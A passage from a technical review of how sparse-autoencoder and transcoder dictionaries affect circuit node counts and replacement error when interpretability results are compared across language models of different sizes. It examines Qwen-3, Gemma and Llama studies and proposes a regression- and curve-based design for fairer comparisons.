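Comparisons between ready-made dictionaries do not show a consistent trend in replacement error with model size. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compared one dictionary each for Pythia-70m, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and found that error fell as the models got larger. The paper attributes this to sparsity. The share of features active at once was more than 100 times higher in the Gemma dictionary than in the Pythia one. OpenAI held the number of active features constant, so the two results do not contradict each other.

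The model family can matter as much as size. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B with an L0 of 69 left 22.4% of the variance unexplained on average, while those for Qwen2.5 7B with an L0 of 65 left 13.2%. The Llama error is 1.7 times the Qwen error, close to the ratio of 1.9 between Haiku and 18L, even though the Llama and Qwen models are about the same size. A researcher comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore mistake a difference of this kind for an effect of scale.

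The text used to train a dictionary also affects replacement error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on a single domain and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries on the same, unchanged models. The specialised dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every L0, for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

Evidence from autoencoders may also be too optimistic for circuits. Lieberum and colleagues found that at the same L0, transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than autoencoders on MLP outputs did. They mention three possible explanations, none of which has been established. Transcoders may work less well on larger models or newer architectures, the implementation may contain errors, or JumpReLU may help autoencoders more than transcoders.

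*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides public material for a much better test, with dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every model has autoencoders and transcoders for all layers at two widths, about 16,000 and 256,000 features per layer, with the same two L0 targets. Four layers at matching relative depths have additional widths and sparsity levels. Some settings also include several random seeds, so a test could estimate how much of a difference is due to chance.

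The release report plots error against sparsity for the 1B model. Measuring the same curves for all five sizes would test OpenAI's finding on open models and extend it to transcoders. With several widths per model, researchers could also check how much the result depends on dictionary width.

### What the error contains

The size of the replacement error does not show how many features it hides, because the error could consist of features that a wider dictionary would find or of activity that no sparse dictionary represents well.

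Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and recorded the error vector that a sparse autoencoder left for each one. They then looked for the single matrix *B* that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \left\|B\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})\right\|.$$

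Such a test would detect a missing feature. If the dictionary has no feature for some property, the model's direction for that property remains in the error, and a linear map can recover the property's strength from the activation. Mistakes the autoencoder introduces, such as activating the wrong features, should be harder to predict linearly.

The prediction explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. Predictions of the error's squared length explained 70–95% of the variance. Wider dictionaries had less predictable error vectors, as one would expect if they had learned some of the missing features. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, when L0 was similar, the predictable part of the error shrank as width grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant.

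To check whether the two parts differ in kind, the team trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were less interpretable. The small difference in reconstruction supports the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features, but does not show that it contains none.

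Shi and colleagues caution that the reported percentages average over the coordinates of the error vector, so they are not necessarily shares of its total variance. They add that a predictable error need not consist of interpretable features. Engels and colleagues themselves propose that activations may include a dense component, spread over many dimensions, which would remain in the error however well training worked.

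For node counts, how much of the error is predictable matters more than the total error. A wider dictionary could turn part of the predictable error into feature nodes, while much of the remaining error might stay in error nodes at any width. Two models with 20% error each could therefore have very different numbers of features missing from their node counts. Engels and colleagues found both kinds of error in models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, but two sizes are too few to show whether larger models have proportionally more undiscovered features.

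Some of the error seems to be information that another dictionary has already captured. Choosing the active features more carefully for each input reduced the unpredictable part of the error slightly. Using a linear transformation of the outputs of autoencoders from earlier parts of the model reduced it more. An error node in one layer may therefore carry information that features in earlier layers represent, in which case the graph is missing a connection between features it already contains.

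Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different widths for Gemma 2 9B and found that the wide ones did badly on most of the tokens that the narrow ones reconstructed badly. Widening a dictionary lowers the average error, but the same prompts remain difficult. The choice of prompts can therefore favour one model, for instance if a test set contains more text that the larger model's dictionary handles poorly.

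Earlier tokens are also easier to reconstruct, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. Most circuit studies use much shorter prompts, so average errors measured on long texts may overstate the error in those studies' graphs.

### How much behaviour depends on the error

An activation can vary a lot in a direction that hardly affects the output, so the share of unexplained variance does not directly measure how much behaviour is lost. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a proprietary model that separated concept vectors into two components. The first typically contained 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the second component did so in 5%.

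Reducing reconstruction error can also add features that don't help explain the model's answer. In the GPT-2 study by Braun and colleagues, the direction with the highest variance at one location had no functional effect after the first token. Shi and colleagues report that a standard dictionary assigned 593 features to this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output assigned two.

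Researchers commonly measure the functional effect by substituting the reconstruction for the original activation and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this with a GPT-4 autoencoder of 16 million features. The reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the damage caused by setting the activation to zero, a standard baseline, but the modified GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

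The second measure is more informative for comparing models of different sizes. Setting the activation to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A shortfall of a few percent on that scale can still equal much of the improvement from training with more compute. A dictionary for a large model may therefore miss some of the abilities that distinguish that model from a smaller one, and a graph built from the dictionary would not show them.

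Substitution can also improve predictions. *ScopeSAE* reports a normalised error of 0.24 for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, yet inserting the reconstruction lowered the model's loss on the test text by 0.20.

Researchers have disagreed about whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee (2024) found that they damage predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another. The model may simply be less sensitive to random directions. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error each raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither part is safe to ignore.

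Circuit researchers encountered the problem before attribution graphs existed. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features and error terms for the residual stream, attention and MLPs. They tested circuits in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B with and without the error nodes. Shi and colleagues report that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit could perform. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

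A likely reason is that later layers receive all their information through the residual stream. An error in the stream can remove the results of many earlier layers, while an error in an attention or MLP output affects only one contribution to it. McDougall and colleagues similarly found that in Gemma 3, autoencoders for the residual stream raised the loss more than those for attention and MLP outputs, although the share of unexplained variance was about the same.

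The experiment by Marks and colleagues implies that a researcher looking for the smallest circuit that retains 80% of performance might find none without the error nodes. With them, a small circuit could reach that threshold because a few error nodes account for much of that performance. If this happens more often in the larger model, its circuit may look as compact as the smaller model's while explaining less.

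Attribution graphs have MLP errors but no residual-stream errors, so the severity of the older result does not carry over directly. But Lindsey and colleagues write that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's case studies on Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Comparing models only on prompts with readable graphs would leave out many of the cases where the larger model's circuit is hardest to see.

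### Why low error does not guarantee the right circuit

Error nodes make a local replacement model reproduce the original output exactly, whatever mechanism its features use. Without this correction, errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in 18L with the largest dictionary's reconstructions, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

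As a stricter test, the team perturbed the local replacement model and the original model at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in later layers' activations. The two models agree exactly before the perturbation, but the error nodes are constants, so the replacement model cannot reproduce any change the perturbation causes in the missing part of the original computation.

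One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was still about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over the following layers, changes in the replacement model still pointed in roughly the right direction, but their size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause much of the error in size, because the replacement model, unlike the original, cannot rescale its activations after a perturbation.

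Wider dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but the changes that followed a perturbation agreed slightly less well with the original model in direction and had larger errors in size. Per-layer transcoders agreed in direction about as well as cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but it accumulated slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

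Reconstruction error can thus improve as width grows while agreement under perturbation gets worse. If a researcher widened a large model's dictionary until its error matched the small model's, the large model's graph might still be the less accurate of the two. Depth could add to the problem, because mismatches can accumulate over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues report their detailed perturbation results for 18L, so those results do not show how much worse the mismatch becomes in a deeper model such as Qwen-3 14B.

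## What existing comparisons across model sizes hold fixed

The most detailed comparison of feature circuits across model sizes so far, by Hanna and Ameisen, keeps dictionary width fixed while the expansion factor and L0 vary. It uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### What the Qwen-3 study tested

To study whether models plan, Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two causal effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word makes the model output that word at a later position. In backward planning, the same representation also makes the model output a context that suits the word. A model that answers "an accountant" has to choose "an" before "accountant", so its choice of article is a simple test of backward planning.

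The main dataset contains 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which require "an". A second has 360 subtraction problems about animals, where the model must choose "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. A third has 411 Spanish descriptions that require "el" or "la".

All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. On the "an" examples, the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models were sometimes right, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time. In the subtraction task, the 4B model chose "is" slightly less often than chance, while the 8B and 14B models always chose it correctly. The smaller models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

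Hanna and Ameisen then built attribution graphs and looked for planning features. A feature qualified if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They measured how much influence passed through these features, changed their activations, and counted the features in each model.

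### One width, five expansion factors

At equal width, the smallest model's expansion factor is five times that of the largest. L0 also differs across the models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured L0 for four of the five models, in the layer two-thirds of the way through each. They also recorded how many features fired at least once on their sample of web text.

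| Qwen-3 model | Layers | Residual width | Expansion factor | L0 in the measured layer | Features that fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 160 | no figure | no figure |
| 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 80 | 19 | 85% |
| 4B | 36 | 2,560 | 64 | 35 | 93% |
| 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 40 | 44 | 95% |
| 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 32 | 56 | 99% |

L0 nearly triples between the 1.7B and 14B models. If the same share of active features met the definition of a planning feature in both, the 14B model would have nearly three times as many planning features per token. The 14B model's L0 may be higher because the model represents more things at once, or because of the sparsity settings.

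The evidence on L0 is also inconsistent. Mao and colleagues described their 14B dictionary as sparser than their 4B and 8B ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only one layer per model, so an average over all layers could rank the models differently. Hanna and Ameisen call the activation function ReLU, while Shabalin and Piotrowski list it as JumpReLU.

The difference in expansion factor probably has the opposite effect on the count. When a dictionary is wide relative to the model, feature splitting gives it more specific features, such as one for "accountant", which are more likely to meet the definition. This should raise the count most in the smallest models, yet Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features in them. The fixed width is therefore a less plausible explanation of the trend than the rising L0.

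The limit of 7,500 feature nodes per graph matters because the 14B model probably activates many more features than the 1.7B model. A typical "a/an" prompt, with its example sentence, has about 20 tokens. If every layer had the L0 in the table, such a prompt would activate about 10,600 features in the 1.7B model and 44,800 in the 14B model. The software would then trace the inputs of about 70% of the active features in the 1.7B model and 17% in the 14B model.

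The limit probably omits the less important features, but the share of influence that passes through planning features could still depend on how much of the graph it removes. The number of planning features should not depend on this, since the definition requires only that a feature is active on the last token. Hanna and Ameisen pruned nodes at 80% of total influence, but they don't report how many nodes the pruned graphs contain in total.

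### Which findings depend on the transcoders

The behavioural tests do not require transcoders, so Hanna and Ameisen could also run them on Qwen-3 32B, which had none. The base models did better than the instruction-tuned models on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and worse on "is". The size at which planning appears to begin therefore depends on how the models were trained and is not fixed by the Qwen-3 architecture.

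The intervention results depend less on the transcoders than the feature counts do. Hanna and Ameisen set a model's planning features to zero when it had answered correctly and multiplied their activations by five when it had answered incorrectly. On "an" examples, zeroing the features reduced the probability of the correct article and amplifying them raised it sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. On "a" examples, neither change had much effect. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

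These experiments run on the original model. The software changes the MLP's output only by adding the change in the chosen features' output, so everything the transcoder failed to reconstruct stays in place. A large effect is therefore good evidence that the chosen features matter, even if the dictionary lacks many others.

The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. In the Spanish task, the models' recall of "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%, and the interventions had almost no effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to a lack of planning features, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese. The result would be the same if the transcoders had failed to capture the relevant features.

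Effect sizes are not fully comparable between models either. Multiplying activations helped slightly more in the larger models, but a model with more planning features also has more features changed at once. The random control accounts for this within each model by changing the same number of features, but it does not make that number equal across models.

An intervention can also detect features that a dictionary has missed. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another and checked whether the model's measure word changed to match. (Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread".) The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. When they froze all other features, so that the planning features could act only directly, the effects were about half as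 large. Later MLP layers must therefore have contributed, but counting nodes would have missed this because the graphs often contained no feature for the specific measure word.

### Planning features in each model

On the "an" examples, the two smallest models had very few active planning features. The 4B and 8B models had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they did not. The 14B model had many either way, though slightly fewer when it was wrong.

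The difference between correct and incorrect answers is stronger evidence than the difference between models. Both sets of the 4B model's answers were analyzed with the same transcoders, so neither width nor the sparsity settings can explain why one set has more planning features. Vocabulary might still explain part of the difference, because a common word is more likely to have its own feature and may also be easier for the model to plan for.

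Comparing the 1.7B model with the 14B model offers no such protection. The larger model may have more representations of planned words, or its transcoders may just have more active features of every kind. Dividing the number of planned-word features by L0 would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

Even with one model and one dictionary, the number of planning features in a circuit is a poor guide to how much the circuit relies on them. The "a" and "an" examples had about the same number of planning features, but changing those features had a substantial effect only on the "an" examples. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model needs planning features mainly to overcome its tendency to choose the more common article, "a".

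Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a transcoder may miss features that the model has. In the subtraction task, features for the answer 1, and to a lesser extent 2 and 3, were more common than features for larger numbers. The models may have special representations for small numbers because these are frequent, or it may be that "higher numbers also have corresponding features, but transcoders miss these". Hanna and Ameisen leave the question open. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, an absence of planning features could likewise be due to either the model or the transcoder.

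One of the study's explanations rests on a feature count. To study longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets. In some of the larger models' circuits, they found that features for a specific rhyming word were active before the model reached that word. Amplifying these features in unrelated stories sometimes changed the preceding words to fit the rhyming word, as in "a recurring dream". This happened more often in larger models, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that larger models have more such features.

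The experiment amplified all the features found for a word, so a dictionary with more features per word would also have steered the model more strongly. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the context to it.

### Attention roles in Gemma and Llama

The Qwen-3 study used one model family and one set of transcoders, but comparisons across families can hold much less fixed. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using only their weights, partly to find how many features help direct attention in the next layer.

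An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones. Liu and Deng computed a query **q**<sub>i</sub> and a key **k**<sub>i</sub> for every feature by passing its decoder vector through the head's weights. They then treated the whole dictionary as if it were competing for one head's attention:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

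Here *d<sub>head</sub>* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *n* is the dictionary width. A feature is a "query specialist" if its ten strongest targets together receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one head. A feature is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, it receives on average more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Because *n* appears in the formula, the results depend on dictionary width by definition.

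| Model | Query specialists (95% threshold) | Query specialists (25% threshold) | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 69.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 79.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 28.8% | 0.9% |

Gemma 2 9B has 5.5 times the share of query specialists found in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size. Liu and Deng name dictionary width as a possible cause, since the Llama dictionaries have 32,768 features per layer and the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries have 16,384. They suggest three ways this difference in width could matter, and simple calculations show how much of the gap each could explain.

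First, the same number of specialists is a smaller percentage of a larger dictionary. This could account for at most a factor of two in the gap. The percentages correspond to about 8,800 query specialists per layer in Gemma and 3,200 in Llama, so most of the gap remains.

Second, a wider dictionary spreads attention over more features. If the Gemma dictionary doubled in width because every feature gained an exact copy, a feature's ten strongest targets would be its five strongest original targets and their copies. Together, these would receive at least half as much attention as the original ten, so a specialist whose top ten targets received 95% of its attention would still have at least 47.5% on its new top ten. In Llama, only 28.8% of features pass a 25% threshold, so doubling the width in this way cannot explain the difference.

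The third suggestion is feature splitting. Liu and Deng consider a feature with decoder vector **x** that splits into two parts, α**x** and (1 − α)**x**, and show that each part would have a proportionally lower score. But their method normalises each decoder vector before computing the query, and the derivation leaves this step out. With normalisation, both parts would have the same score as the original feature, because they differ from it only in length.

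Splitting would change the score only if the parts pointed in different directions, and then the score could rise or fall. Suppose a feature splits into two perpendicular parts of equal length. If both parts match a key equally well, each has 71% of the original score. If only one matches the key, that part has 141%. Splitting might still contribute to the low Llama figure, but the published argument does not establish this.

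Other explanations are at least as plausible. Different teams trained the Gemma and Llama dictionaries, and a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are much less alike in the Llama dictionaries. Gemma also uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, while Llama uses separate ones. The comparison shows roughly how much feature statistics can differ between models of similar size.

The increase in the share of specialist features from Gemma 2 2B to 9B may simply be due to the number of heads. A feature counts as a specialist if it qualifies in at least one head, and the 9B model has 16 heads per layer, compared with eight in the 2B model. If the chance of qualifying in any one head were the same in both models and independent between heads, the share would rise from 39.5% to 63%. The actual share in the 9B model is 53.8%, so the increase does not show that its features are individually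 more specialised.

As in the Qwen-3 study, the interventions are more convincing than the counts. Liu and Deng found that, in at least 93% of pairs in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a query specialist changed attention in the relevant head more than removing a comparable feature did. The specialists are therefore real in both models, even though their counts may not be comparable.

Thresholds set separately for each model can make models look alike. In the same paper, Liu and Deng used three measures to find features with a clear word-level meaning, and set each threshold at the median of one layer in each model. The average shares of features that passed all three were 24.0% for Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% for Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These shares are similar partly because a median threshold ensures that half the features in the chosen layer pass each test.

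### Node counts from 117 million to 70 billion parameters

Unlike the studies above, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* reports the number of nodes in feature circuits over a wide range of model sizes. It fixes the expansion factor at eight, so the dictionaries get wider as the models do. The table below covers its main task, addition modulo 113. The last column is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

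| Model | Layers | Features per layer | Nodes | Nodes per layer | Accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 6,144 | 49 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 8,192 | 71 | 3.0 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16,384 | 124 | 5.2 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 20,480 | 156 | 4.9 | 0.89 |
| Llama-7B | 32 | 32,768 | 198 | 6.2 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | 80 | 65,536 | 347 | 4.3 | 0.82 |

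The node count rises sevenfold while the parameter count rises about 600-fold, and the paper concludes that circuits grow more slowly than models. But the number of layers also rises nearly sevenfold, so the smallest and largest models have almost the same number of nodes per layer. In each of the three families, the larger model has fewer nodes per layer than the smaller one. Repeated amplification in deeper models could therefore account for most of the growth.

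The falling accuracy may instead cause the table to understate the growth. The paper treats a circuit as sufficient if it preserves more than 90% of the full model's accuracy, and the circuits for the three largest models fall short of this. Raising them to the level of GPT-2 Small's circuit would probably require more nodes.

Several other things change with model size. The three families differ in training data, and the number of features active at once ranges from 32 to 128 depending on the model. Every dictionary was trained on 100 million tokens, although the widest has more than ten times as many features per layer as the narrowest. The paper's dictionaries, which it calls cross-layer transcoders, are closer to sparse autoencoders than to the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues. They are trained to reconstruct each layer's own activations, with an added loss term for predicting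 the next layer's features.

The paper's numbers are also open to doubt. It gives no confidence intervals. It also does not report how often the full models solve the task, so 97% of GPT-2 Small's accuracy could still be very low. It describes features with frequencies that correspond to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and 113.

Circuits from different papers are even harder to compare. Shi and colleagues cite circuits of roughly 100 features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about twice the size of the arithmetic circuit in the larger GPT-2 Small. Charting the two figures together would suggest that circuits shrink as models grow, but the circuits also perform different tasks.

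### Public dictionaries for several model sizes

A few public collections cover more than one model size in the same family, and each holds something different fixed. The table gives expansion factors in order from the smallest model to the largest.

| Collection | Models | Type | Features per layer | Expansion factor | L0 per layer | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 transcoders | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer transcoder | 163,840 | 160 to 32 | 19 to 56 (from 1.7B) | none in the planning study |
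| Gemma Scope, narrow | 2B and 9B | sparse autoencoder | 16,384 | 7 to 5 | several settings | curves for both models |
| Gemma Scope, wide | 2B and 9B | sparse autoencoder | 65,536 and 131,072 | 28 to 37 | several settings | curves for both models |
| Gemma Scope 2, lower L0 setting | 1B to 27B | per-layer transcoder | 262,144 | 228 to 49 | 41 to 47 | curve for 1B in the release report |

For the Gemma Scope series with matching sparsity coefficients, Lieberum and colleagues also scaled both models' activations to the same average squared length. With a coefficient of 0.0006, an additional active feature improves the training loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.06% of that average. The penalty per active feature relative to error is therefore the same for both models, but L0 can differ if one model's activations take more features to reconstruct. For the 27B model, the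 collection has only dictionaries of 131,072 features at three layers, which are too few layers for complete circuits.

Llama Scope, the collection that Liu and Deng used for Llama 3.1 8B, covers only that model, so it can't be used to compare model sizes. The related Llama transcoders come in two widths, which makes them useful as a control.

Gemma Scope 2 comes closest to fixing both width and L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski used it to study "neuron features", transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. In the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, neuron features make up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model, 8.9% for the 4B, 15.6% for the 12B and 37.1% for the 27B.

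They attribute such increases to larger models having more neurons while the transcoder width stays the same. This can explain only part of the rise, because the number of neurons per layer grows by a factor of 3.1, while the share of neuron features grows by a factor of 6.3.

Dictionary width alone can substantially change the share of neuron features. The two Llama transcoders are for the same model and have almost equal L0, at 52 and 53, but one has 32,768 features per layer and the other has 131,072. Neuron features make up 39.4% of the narrower dictionary and 16.2% of the wider one. This difference is about as large as the one between Gemma 3 12B and 27B.

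A second statistic, the share of all feature activations that come from neuron features, is much less sensitive to width. It is 64.9% for the narrower Llama transcoder and 59.2% for the wider one, a drop of about 6 points for a fourfold increase in expansion factor. In Gemma 3, the expansion factor falls by a factor of 4.7 from the 1B model to the 27B model, and the share rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. If width has a similar effect in both families, it explains only a small part of this 25-point rise, and most of the rise probably reflects a difference between the models.

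## Matching dictionaries and comparing curves

The two Llama 3.1 8B transcoders share the same underlying model, so comparing them shows how much a statistic depends on dictionary width. Most published comparisons use only one dictionary per model, so differences in node counts could come from the model, the dictionary, or both.

### Why one dictionary per model is not enough

Suppose the node count *N* depends on the model, the dictionary width *n*, L0 and the replacement score *R*. A simple regression for this is

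$$\log N = \mu_m + b_n \log n + b_k \log L_0 + b_R R + \varepsilon,$$

where μ<sub>m</sub> is a separate constant for each model and ε is chance variation. A researcher who compares a small model A with a large model B wants to know μ<sub>B</sub> − μ<sub>A</sub>. This is the logarithm of the ratio between their node counts when width, L0 and replacement score are all equal, so a value of 0.69 means that B has twice as many nodes.

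With one dictionary per model, the only information about this difference is

$$\log \frac{N_B}{N_A} = (\mu_B - \mu_A) + b_n \log \frac{n_B}{n_A} + b_k \log \frac{L_{0,B}}{L_{0,A}} + b_R (R_B - R_A).$$

That is one equation with four unknowns. Suppose B has twice as many nodes and twice the L0, while width and score are equal. Two explanations fit perfectly. The node count might be proportional to L0, with no difference between the models, or it might not depend on L0, in which case the difference between the models accounts for all of the doubling.

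This is perfect collinearity, because the model a graph comes from determines its dictionary width and L0. More prompts don't help, because even a thousand graphs from the same two dictionaries only give a more precise estimate of the total difference. More models with one dictionary each don't help either, since each adds another constant.

A researcher could replace the constants with a straight-line trend in model size, but the trend may be almost collinear with L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured L0 for four Qwen-3 models, and across those models the logarithms of L0 and parameter count have a correlation of 0.98.

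The effects can be estimated separately only if width and L0 vary within each model. Gemma Scope 2 meets this condition because it has two widths and two L0 targets for each of its five model sizes. That makes 20 sets of transcoders, enough to estimate five model constants and three slopes.

### What the coefficients would mean

For unpruned graphs, *b<sub>n</sub>* should be close to 0 and *b<sub>k</sub>* close to 1, because the node count is roughly L0 multiplied by the number of tokens. After pruning, neither value is known in advance. A positive *b<sub>n</sub>* would mean that wider dictionaries give more nodes at the same L0 and replacement score, as they would if broad features split into overlapping ones. If *b<sub>R</sub>* were 4, a replacement score 0.1 higher would correspond to about 1.5 times as many nodes.

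Researchers set the other variables, but the replacement score results from both the model and the dictionary. A regression that includes the score estimates how many nodes each model needs for an equally complete explanation. Without it, the regression estimates how many nodes appear when both dictionaries have the same width and L0. The two estimates can differ, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

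The additive form also assumes that each variable multiplies the count by the same factor, whatever the values of the others. This may not hold, because the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reconstruction error in GPT-4 includes the product of log *k* and log *n*. In that formula, doubling the width removes 11% of the error that width can reduce when 32 features are active, and 14% when 128 are. Node counts may well have a similar interaction.

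An interaction between model and width would be a bigger problem. Suppose each doubling of the width raises the count by 20% in the small model and by 5% in the large one. If the counts are equal at 16,384 features per layer, the small model's count is 1.7 times the large one's at 262,144. The difference between the models then depends on the width. The 20 sets in Gemma Scope 2 are enough to fit separate width and L0 slopes for every model, but two widths are too few to determine whether the relationship is curved.

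### What "the same configuration" can mean

With only one dictionary per model, researchers can try to make the unwanted terms zero by giving both models the same configuration. This is ambiguous when the models differ in width and depth. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 dimensions, while Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 dimensions. If the 1B model's dictionary has 262,144 features and an L0 of 45 in each layer, at least three dictionaries for the 27B model have an equal claim to be the same:

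| Held equal | Features per layer in the 27B model | L0 per layer in the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all layers | 110,000 | 19 |
| Value per layer | 262,144 | 45 |
| Value relative to residual width | 1,220,000 | 210 |

The largest value is 11 times the smallest. Researchers can match dictionaries by results or compute instead of by settings.

| Matching rule | Reasonable if | What can still differ |
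|---|---|---|
| Equal width per layer | each layer has about as many features to find in both models | expansion factor, L0, error |
| Equal expansion factor | the number of features grows in proportion to the residual stream | width, L0, amount of splitting |
| Equal L0 per layer | both models use about as many features at once | width, error, total L0 |
| Equal normalised error | a given share of missing variance matters equally in both models | width, L0, amount of splitting |
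| Equal replacement score | paths through the two graphs are about equally long | width, L0, error at each step |
| Equal training compute | the question is what a fixed budget can reveal | width, training tokens, error |

Dictionaries of equal width may differ in how many features they use. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK transcoders for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, one in each of two codebases, both with 262,144 features and 64 active at a time. On a sample of about 200,000 tokens, 259,000 features fired at least once in one transcoder and 83,000 in the other. It would be safer to match the number of features in use, counted on the same text.

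Two dictionaries can satisfy several rules at once and still differ greatly. The two *CLT-Forge* dictionaries match in expansion factor, explained variance and replacement score (about 0.8), but their L0 differs by a factor of 2.25.

Equal width and L0 do not ensure equal scores either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for four Gemma 3 models, using transcoders with nearly the same width and L0. The median replacement score was 0.62 for the 1B model, 0.56 for the 4B, 0.50 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B. They chose prompts that each model answered correctly without being too certain, so the prompts may have differed in difficulty. Still, the trend suggests that counts from these dictionaries would cover a smaller share of the computation in the larger models.

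Raising the large model's score to match is hard if its graphs have longer paths. For the score to stay at 0.64 when complete paths have four steps instead of two, the share of each node's input that comes from error nodes has to fall from 20% to 10.6%. *CLT-Forge* reports that training directly for the score gave unstable, noisy results.

### Equal error usually means unequal width

Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed L0. According to the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to Gemma 2 9B, reducing the unexplained variance from 31% to 25%, for example to match a small model's dictionary, would take about 135,000 features instead of 16,384, or about eight times the width. No width would bring the error below the curve's floor.

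The wider dictionary probably splits more features, so matching the error makes the two dictionaries differ in splitting. Matching the width avoids some of this but leaves more of the large model's computation in error nodes. Raising L0 instead would directly increase the unpruned count.

Some of the extra width may not go to new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse features that vary in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. A sparse autoencoder can keep lowering its error by covering such a shape with a growing number of narrow features. In one regime of their model, the dictionary learns far fewer true features than it has units. Their discussion of whether real dictionaries are in this regime is only preliminary. If they are, the eightfold increase in width could add many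 nodes but few new concepts.

Matching on error also requires the same type of dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections lower the error without a corresponding gain in replacement score, and only some of the transcoders that *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists have them.

### Comparing curves

No single match removes all the differences, so a stronger design trains several dictionaries for each model and compares whole curves. It could work as follows:

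1. For each model, train dictionaries at several widths, with several values of L0 at each width.
2. Build attribution graphs for the same prompts and the same target, such as the difference between two logits.
3. Prune each graph at many thresholds, counting the removed nodes as errors.
4. Plot the number of feature nodes against the score of the pruned graph, and compare the models only at scores that both can reach.

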